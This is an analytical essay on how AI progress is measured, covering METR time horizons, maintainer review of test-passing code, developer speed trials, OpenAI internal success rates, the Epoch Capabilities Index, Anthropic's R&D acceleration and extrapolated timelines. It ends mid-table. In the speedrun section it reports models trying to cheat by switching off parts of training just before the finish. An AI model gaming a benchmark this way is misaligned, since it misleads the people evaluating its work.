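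But success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. This suggests that METR's chart overstates the length of messy tasks AI can do but gets the rate of improvement roughly right. The evidence isn't strong, because even the messier half was tidy compared with ordinary office work, and the comparison included no models after early 2025. Since then, companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

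### Code that passes its tests

Automatic scoring is the easiest of these differences to study, because people can review the same work that a program has scored. In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The tasks took the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then judged whether a maintainer (someone who decides what goes into a project) could accept the code as it stood.

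None of the code was good enough to use without fixes. Even when it worked, it typically had too few tests, poor documentation or formatting that broke the project's rules. METR estimated that fixing a working piece of code would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a person needed for the whole task. The automatic score therefore overstated what the agent could finish alone, but the agent was more useful than its holistic score of zero suggests.

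METR published a larger study in March 2026 using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source projects and automatic tests check the fixes. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to include them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that had already gone into the projects, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

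Rejecting half of an agent's passing work can cut its time horizon by much more than half. The invented agent with a two-hour horizon passes 86% of 15-minute tasks. If reviewers reject half of those passes, the agent produces usable work on only 43% of the tasks. That is below the 50% success rate that defines the horizon, so its horizon for usable work is shorter than 15 minutes.

The agents in the SWE-bench study couldn't respond to reviews, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code and resubmit it. Some of the rejected changes may have needed only one more round. METR also found that the rate of acceptance by maintainers rose nearly 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but it considered this result shaky. The messiness analysis found the opposite about the trend, and neither result is reliable enough to outweigh the other.

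### Do developers work faster with AI?

Companies can benefit from an agent that can't finish a job alone, as long as it saves their staff time. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools saved time for 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI tools. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

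The tasks took about two hours on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers used most, had a time horizon of an hour. But these developers knew their code extremely well. Going by METR's earlier comparison, regular maintainers would need only 3 to 12 minutes for a task that counts as an hour on METR's chart. Explaining a task that short to an AI model and checking the result can easily take longer than doing it, so the model could fail to help even though someone who knew only the chart would probably have expected it to help at least a little.

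METR repeated the experiment with newer models. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. In its February 2026 report, METR concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, and that the raw results probably understate by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk working without it. The study therefore missed the tasks most likely to show a large benefit.

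Developers had also begun running several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. Suppose someone who needs an hour per task without AI starts three agents and finishes three tasks after 90 minutes. If the trial records 90 minutes for each task, AI seems to have made the developer 50% slower, even though they did three hours of work in half the time. METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable and is looking for other methods.

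The change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up is consistent with the rise in time horizons over the same months. It can't confirm how fast time horizons rose, because METR has measured this effect on speed only twice and knows that the second measurement is biased.

### How far does a research budget go?

In July 2026, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, a measure with no pass mark. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more with a smaller budget, and the person achieves more with a larger one.

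METR estimated how much work goes into speed gains in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR calls this figure very uncertain.

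A hypothetical agent gains 1% from the first $1,000 spent and 0.1% from each further $1,000, while a person gains 0.4% from every $1,000. After $3,000, both have gained 1.2%, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000.

METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the contest's March 2026 record. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, whereas people would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could be included, but that most of them only adjusted settings. The models also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

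These results contradict METR's chart less than they might seem to. By METR's estimate of human costs, $3,300 pays for about 21 hours of a person's work, fairly close to the time horizons of the best models that spring. However, the agents did poorly with larger budgets. A time horizon can't measure this because each of METR's tasks ends when the agent reaches the pass mark. Research has no pass mark, and later gains are usually harder to find.

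Six models on one problem are a small sample, and METR didn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that summer. Every agent also worked alone. People who used agents only where they are cheap might do better than people or agents alone, although METR warns that in some of its earlier experiments people with AI did worse than people without it.

### Tasks that need judgment

A program can measure how long a training run takes but not whether a research idea is worth pursuing. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared the models' performance with people's.

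The models did worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America, which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. The article also says that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

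Only the ratings are quoted from METR, while "useful" is the journalists' summary. Both statements can be true if the bar marks a competent design rather than one METR would adopt. The first statement alone would suggest that models had made no progress at this task, and the second alone might suggest that they could already do it. The designs probably improved a good deal in a year, but METR's staff still had no use for them.

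METR probably used an existing dataset for the philosophical arguments. In its pre-release tests of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of rated arguments. The ratings make it possible to score a model's judgment when there is no single correct answer, but the scores are only as reliable as the raters' judgment.

Neither task gives a growth rate comparable with the time horizon's. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is progress, but it can't be converted into a number of doublings. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. Companies can train models on thousands of coding problems with automatic checks, but they may have to wait months to find out whether a research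 direction was a good one.

### How often agents succeed inside OpenAI

OpenAI can observe what happens when researchers give agents their everyday work, which METR can only imitate. OpenAI first published success rates for this work in September 2026. An AI agent reviews the delegated tasks, judges whether each one succeeded, and estimates how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

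By October, as OpenAI reported in November, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, to 46%, and the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had risen from 13% to 35%. The rates differ widely between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) give these figures:

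| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing software for running finished models | 25% |

Agents that fail half the time can still be useful. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. A researcher can start several agents, keep what works and discard the rest. But the researcher has to notice what doesn't work, and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

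### Is the chart wrong by a factor of 33?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to estimate the gap between METR's chart and real research. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. By his estimate, benchmarks predict 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

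Naam's ratios imply benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's model and six for Google's. Naam inferred these horizons, which METR didn't measure, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. He used the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so an error of five points would double or halve his ratios. But nine hours is plausible for GPT-6 Astra. Its 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which would put its 80% horizon between 7 and 10 hours.

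The internal figure is less certain. METR repairs or removes faulty tasks, but a researcher can give an agent an ambiguous or impossible request, and the agent's tools can break. Naam raises OpenAI's reported figure to 16 minutes to allow for this, and finds that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to such failures. Drawing METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates for October, and treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes before any adjustment, which matches Naam's adjusted figure by coincidence. If one task in ten was impossible, the agents succeeded on 51% and 39% of the others, and the horizon rises to 26 minutes.

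Success inside OpenAI also differs somewhat from success on METR's tasks. METR's agents work alone, whereas more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data involved at least one human intervention. If these assisted tasks count as successes, the internal figures overstate what the agents can do alone, and the real gap is wider than Naam thinks. TechRadar describes the November rates as work completed without human intervention. If so, the standard is stricter, and part of the gap arises because researchers may step in for convenience during everyday sessions, while nobody can in METR's tests.

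The largest uncertainty is whether OpenAI's classifier estimates the working time of an expert or of a newcomer to the project. OpenAI's September post describes the estimate only as the time "a human would take". METR times capable people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert could be up to ten times as fast. He considers this too little to explain a 33-fold gap, which is true if it is the only cause. But if the classifier estimates an expert's time, a tenfold difference in speed would reduce the gap to about 3-fold. Using the range of 5 to 18 from METR's comparison of maintainers and outsiders, the remaining gap would be between about 2-fold and 7-fold, and messy tasks and imperfect requests could plausibly account for that. If the classifier instead estimates a newcomer's time, this correction doesn't apply and most of the 33-fold gap still needs explaining.

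Whichever is right, a manager shouldn't expect an agent with a nine-hour benchmark horizon to reliably do a day of an experienced researcher's work. Naam's criticism holds for that purpose even if most of the gap has an innocent explanation.

His claim about growth is weaker. The same calculation for March and October gives the following:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
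|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

The internal 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's new suite but faster than the seven months of METR's original trend. The internal 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. Naam looks only at the 80% horizon, where internal progress seems to have nearly stalled, but at 50% it continued at a pace not very different from METR's.

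The two differ because the October curve is flatter, as with Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's own tasks. With only two groups of tasks, the slope is extremely uncertain. If the agents had succeeded on 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16, even though the agents had done worse. Naam had more of OpenAI's data, including a longer series of months, so his estimate may be steadier than this one, but it has the same weakness if it relies on a fitted curve.

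The flattening could also be real. Vague requests and broken tools can make an agent fail on a ten-minute task as easily as on a four-hour one, and a better model may not help much with either problem. Agents would then keep getting better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones, a pattern Marcus suspects METR's 50% chart hides. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't help show whether this is happening.

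Changes in what researchers choose to delegate may also explain part of the improvement in the internal trend, OpenAI warned, according to Infobae. Suppose researchers used agents only to monitor training runs, where they succeed 79% of the time, and to write software for running finished models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring went from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the model.

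The success rates could also understate how much the agents improved, if the tasks within each length group became harder. OpenAI's September post reports that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, and OpenAI could do something similar by having its March model attempt a sample of the October tasks.

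## Do other measures show the same speed?

Most other measures of AI progress are also rising quickly, and several sped up around 2024, but their rates differ. Time horizons measured by METR's method double every two and a half months in one field and every 20 months in another. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The main evidence METR could publish comes from an index with no natural unit, so it isn't obvious what "twice as fast" means.

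### Time horizons in other fields

METR's method works for any collection of tasks with known human times. In 2025, METR applied it to nine other benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests, computer use and self-driving. Lyptus Research did the same with 291 offensive cybersecurity tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute has made its own estimates for cybersecurity tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) uses 50 problems from Project Euler, a website where people solve mathematical puzzles by writing short programs.

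| Field | Measured by | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and programming contests | METR, 2025 | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use by looking at the screen | METR, 2025 | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | METR, 2025 | – | 20 months |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Lyptus Research | 3.1 or 10.5 hours for one model, depending on its budget | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
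| Cybersecurity | UK AI Security Institute, late 2025 | – | about 8 months |
| Project Euler | Holmes and Schmitt | 4.3 hours | 75 days |

Two fields can have very different horizons and still progress at the same rate. Computer use has a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than software's, which puts it between five and seven doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, computer use trails software by about two years, and the gap stays constant. Self-driving, by contrast, falls further behind every year.

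METR's cross-domain figures are rough. Many of the benchmarks cover a much narrower range of task lengths than METR's own suite, which makes it hard to fit a curve. On some benchmarks, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so a time horizon in minutes means little for those benchmarks.

The cyber results support the claim that progress sped up around 2024, since Lyptus's doubling time is much shorter for the recent period than for the whole period. But cyber horizons still grow more slowly than METR's, which double about every 3.6 months. The UK institute's newer results are above its late-2025 trend, so its eight-month doubling time is probably out of date.

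Lyptus also found that one model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it had a larger budget of tokens, the units in which developers count the text a model produces. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate. The measured trend therefore depends on how testers set the budget. If they raise it for each new model, some of the measured progress comes from the larger budget, but if they keep it fixed, they may miss what newer models can do with long runs.

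Horizons have grown faster on Project Euler than on METR's own tasks. The best horizon on Project Euler rose from about 5 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The trend line there doubles every 75 days, or 29-fold in a year, compared with 10-fold for METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. But the line has only seven points and covers less than a year, and Holmes and Schmitt themselves call it a descriptive statistic, not a stable law. Only three or four of the 50 problems take people longer than the best models' horizons. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 3.4 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.8 to 9.3 hours.

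The human times also differ from METR's. Project Euler records how long after a problem's publication each person solved it, so someone who starts a day late appears to need a day longer. To limit this error, Holmes and Schmitt used the geometric mean of the five fastest times. This compares the models with the fastest of a large group of enthusiasts, which makes the models' horizons shorter. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks is about three and a half times its horizon on Project Euler, and the difference between the people timed could explain the whole gap.

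The way people were chosen can't explain the difference in growth as easily, because the same rule applied to every problem. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew sixfold on Project Euler and a little over threefold on METR's tasks. Models may have improved faster at mathematics than at software in that half-year, but with so few hard problems, luck could also account for much of the difference.

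### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Few benchmarks have human times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the need for them by using item response theory to combine ordinary scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. It assumes that

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve that METR uses. It gives 50% when capability equals difficulty. With α = 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and values of α together by finding the combination that best reproduces the known scores.

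This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy exam and model B scores 88%, so B is two units ahead. On a harder exam, B scores 27% and a newer model, C, scores 73%, so C is two units ahead of B. C is then four units ahead of A, even though A may score close to zero on the hard exam and C close to 100% on the easy one. Researchers can retire saturated benchmarks and add new ones while keeping scores comparable over time, as long as enough models have taken both the old and new benchmarks.

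The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has arbitrary units, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Recently, the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year. Naam's rule of thumb equates five points with one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so this rate implies a doubling about every four months, close to what METR reports. That agreement adds little evidence, though, because the rule comes from comparing the ECI with time horizons.

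### Epoch's test for an acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four metrics:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons on TH1.1
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine learning code

It fitted eight curves to each of them. One was a straight line, which means constant speed. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third allowed one bend, placed wherever it fit the data best. The other five steepen gradually, and the most extreme of these is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

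A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch compared the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the following six months, measured the error, then added the next model and repeated. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models or by drawing a line between one record and the next. Drawing the line keeps more frequent model releases from looking like faster progress.

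On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This dates the change to 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models. However, several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so Epoch could establish that progress had sped up but not the exact growth rate. Epoch also chose to split the models this way knowing that reasoning models had done well, an advantage a real forecaster would not have had.

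WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line best predicted progress on it. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. The result fits Epoch's warning that the speed-up may be limited to tasks with answers that are easy to check. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in speed would be hard to detect, and this one exception doesn't settle how general the acceleration was.

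The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that the ECI and time horizons both began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024. This is weaker evidence than two independent measures would be, because both test largely the same models and lean towards programming and other work that a computer can mark. If companies began training much harder on such work in 2024, both measures would speed up even if models improved no faster at anything else.

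ARC-AGI agrees with these measures more on which models are ahead than on how far ahead they are. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on METR's chart, and a month later it led the first ARC-AGI-3 ranking but scored only 0.50%. GPT-6 Astra raised the record on the Standard harness by more than 30 points in about two months. At its usual pace, the ECI would have risen by two or three points in that time. Any correlation between ARC-AGI and another benchmark also depends heavily on the version and the date, because a version can hardly rank models when nearly all of them fail it or the best ones have saturated it.

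### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

Outsiders normally see only a company's released models, but from August to October 2026, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

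METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and compared growth since October 2025 with growth before it:

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
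| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

If the rate was 1.9 times the old one, Anthropic made almost two years of its earlier progress in one year, but if it was 1.1 times, progress hardly sped up. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one method, so it doesn't include the 1.1 in the second row, which comes from a different method.

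Unreleased models contribute a good deal to the result. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in speed. Adding more internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 times, from 1.7 times in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. The reliance on unreleased models may be why METR's public time horizons don't yet show a second acceleration after the one in 2024. It also means that outsiders can't check the most important data points.

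METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If Anthropic now progresses at twice its earlier rate, then without AI's contribution it would progress at about 1.2 times its earlier rate. METR is confident that the speed-up was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Employees told METR that AI mostly helps them with their research and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions.

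In informal polls on Slack, employees using the newest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, the company would not necessarily move 12 times as fast, because waiting for a training run or a colleague's decision takes as long as before. A researcher who does half of their work 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed finishes everything only 1.8 times as fast.

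Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies to speed up as well. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but he accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

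### Catching up, spending more, or a slow start

Anthropic could have sped up even if the field didn't, because it may have been catching up with its competitors. This is plausible because the estimated speed-up for all developers is smaller, at 1.4 times. Suppose the best models gain 15 points a year and Anthropic used to keep the same pace. To gain 1.9 times as much in one year and end up level with the best, it would have to start 13.5 points behind, or nearly 11 months of progress. It probably wasn't that far behind. Claude Opus 4.5 set the record on METR's chart in November 2025, though it did much worse than GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-2. Catching up could therefore explain part of the speed-up but is unlikely to explain all of it.

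According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two other explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case some of its apparent speed-up didn't happen. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the estimate for all developers less reliable than the one for Anthropic.

METR acknowledges that the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was 20% below its normal pace, then it has sped up by a factor of 1.5, not 1.9. Epoch's result suggests a possible explanation. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, but Anthropic did not release its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 2025. If reasoning models improve twice as fast as others, then Anthropic progressed at the slower rate for 11 months of that period and at the faster rate for only eight. The period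 since October 2025 would then look about 1.4 times as fast as the earlier one, even if the pace had not changed since February 2025. However, the one-off jump that came with reasoning models makes the earlier period look faster, which reduces the apparent speedup.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano object that Anthropic's spending rose too. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer this objection. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter by an OpenAI employee, points out that Anthropic also uses computing power to run its finished models, which write software, design experiments and analyse data. AI companies have enormously increased their use of computing power for this since METR's comparison period.

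This objection is more about what caused the speed-up than whether it happened. An AI company that runs ten times as many agents has both spent more and used more AI, so "due to spending" and "due to AI" can describe the same change. But progress may stay fast on the same budget if each agent has become much better at research, whereas keeping up the pace could cost more and more if Anthropic mainly runs more agents. Telling which is happening would require internal figures on spending and results, and the public report omits much of the relevant evidence.

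Hyperdimensional also asks who specifies the "well-specified tasks" in METR's conclusion, and suspects that people usually do. If so, the finding is good evidence that AI speeds up research that people direct, but not that AI could direct the research itself. This is consistent with what METR's interviewees said.

### Twice as fast in what unit?

These arguments about the size of the speed-up assume that an AECI point always stands for the same amount of capability. Lewis's objection to measuring AI progress is that no existing scale works like this. A capability score can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. In the following invented example, three indices rank the same four models in the same order:

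| Best model of | Index A | Index B | Index C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 2 | 110 | 120 | 105 |
| Year 3 | 120 | 140 | 110 |
| Year 4 | 140 | 160 | 130 |

In the last year, progress was twice as fast as before on index A, no faster on index B and four times as fast on index C. If only the order is known, none of these indexes is more correct than the others.

The ECI uses the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. But it converts those differences into units of capability with a logistic curve, and Epoch assumes the same basic shape for every benchmark. On that curve, going from 50% to 73% is the same improvement as going from 73% to 88%. Real benchmarks can easily depart from this pattern. On MMLU, faulty questions put the real ceiling near 93%, so a model that goes from 88% to 92% has solved most of what was left, but on the curve it still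 has a long way to go.

Any sensible curve puts GPT-5 far above GPT-3.5, so changing the curve's shape would still leave a large rise since 2022. It would mainly change the distances between models that are close together. An estimate that growth doubled within a year depends on those distances, so it is more vulnerable to the objection than the long-run trend is.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which a company can't apply consistently without deciding how to measure speed. Shortly before METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the definition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

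One reply is to tie the scores to how long tasks take people. An hour is the same length whichever models and benchmarks exist, so measurements could disprove a claim such as "the length of tasks that models can complete used to double every four months and now doubles every two." By the five-point rule, a 1.9-fold speed-up on the AECI would imply roughly that change. METR's latest public doubling time, 3.6 months, doesn't show it, but METR calculated that figure without models available only inside companies.

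Time horizons are measured in human time, but gains can be counted in hours or in doublings. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 12 hours. That is a bigger gain in hours than all the progress from the first language models to Opus 4.5, but it is a little over one doubling, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. A straight trend line in doublings doesn't prove that each doubling is an equal step in ability. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, which suggests that some doublings are much easier than others.

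The Project Euler data give another reason for caution about human time. Among problems that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time, it used only about 1.6 times as many tokens per correct answer on a problem that took people twice as long. A time horizon still describes which tasks a model can complete, but a doubled horizon doesn't necessarily mean the model has become twice as capable.

Another reply is to measure economic results, which have a unit that customers care about. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looks at the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini:

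| Year | Growth in revenue | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.2-fold | 7.2 months |
| 2025 | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |
| 2026, annualised from part of the year | 8-fold | 4 months |

Revenue doubling times, calculated here from Todd's growth figures, fell much as METR's did. But total revenue can accelerate without any company growing faster. Todd explains that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and has 90% of the two companies' combined revenue, the total grows about 4.2-fold. Once they have equal revenue, the total grows almost sevenfold, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

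Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product, so it can rise for months after a model stops improving. Todd thinks prices probably understate the value of the models, because competition from free models keeps prices low. Dollars solve the problem of units, but they measure spending on AI, which may speed up or slow down at different times from AI capabilities.

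## Can the trends be extrapolated?

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is 167 hours, nearly 14 times as long, so frontier models would need about 3.8 more doublings to reach a one-month horizon. If the doubling time stays at 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024, they would reach it around January 2027. If it stays at 131 days, the estimate since 2023, they would reach it around June 2027, and at the original paper's 207 days, around April 2028.

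The starting value matters as much as the rate. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, or about 3.7 doublings, nearly as many as the whole climb from 12 hours to a working month. The arrival date therefore varies a great deal:

| Opus 4.6's true horizon | 89 days per doubling | 131 days | 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | May 2027 | November 2027 | December 2028 |
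| 12 hours | January 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 66 hours | June 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |

The 66-hour row already looks wrong, because GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 with a horizon of about 40 hours, though Kinniment and colleagues measured it on a newer task suite. The horizon took seven months to grow from 12 to 40 hours. Doubling every 131 days gives a date within three weeks of Astra's release, whereas doubling every 89 days gives July 2026 and every 207 days gives January 2027. If the horizon grows from Astra's level at the latest reported doubling time of 3.6 months, it will reach a working month in April 2027.

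A line fitted to many models depends less on any one of them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of coding agents and the software market, fits a line to METR's record-setting models since 2023. It finds a doubling time of 129 days, and the line reaches a working month around September 2027, with a range of April 2027 to February 2028. That is three months later than the calculation from Opus 4.6 at almost the same rate, because Opus 4.6 was above the line. A projection from the latest record is likely to start too high, since a model can set a record partly through a lucky measurement. The study's range is too narrow because it reflects only which models go into the fit, not which tasks METR chose.

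The same study's trend line from 2019 reaches a time horizon of one working month in November 2028. At an 80% success rate, the two lines reach that horizon in September 2028 and August 2030.

### Curves that look alike for years

All these dates assume that every doubling takes equally long. Growth could also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, or it could gradually level off. Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours and the next doubling takes four months:

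| Each later doubling takes | Horizon after one year | Time until a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 125 hours | 22 months |
| the same time | 96 hours | 30 months |
| 10% more time than the one before | 81 hours | 41 months |

After a year, the highest projected horizon is only about one and a half times the lowest, which is well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. But the dates when the curves reach a horizon of one working year differ by 19 months. If each doubling keeps taking 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of that period.

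Forecasts that extrapolate time horizons are extremely sensitive to whether doublings are assumed to get shorter or longer. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) examines a 33-parameter forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. Changing only the parameter that controls this assumption could move the model's predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

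METR fits an exponential curve, which matched the data up to March 2025 better than a hyperbola did. But growth only slightly faster than exponential would have been hard to detect over that period, and Epoch AI's later tests didn't rule it out.

A logistic curve looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. METR gives two reasons for not fitting one. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, and small differences in early data would produce wildly different ceilings. In the simplest version, if X is the horizon that exponential growth would give and K is the ceiling, the actual horizon is X / (1 + X/K). Here are two such curves, one with a ceiling of 160 hours (about a working month) and one with a ceiling ten times as high:

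| Exponential growth | Ceiling of 160 hours | Ceiling of 1,600 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.0 hours |
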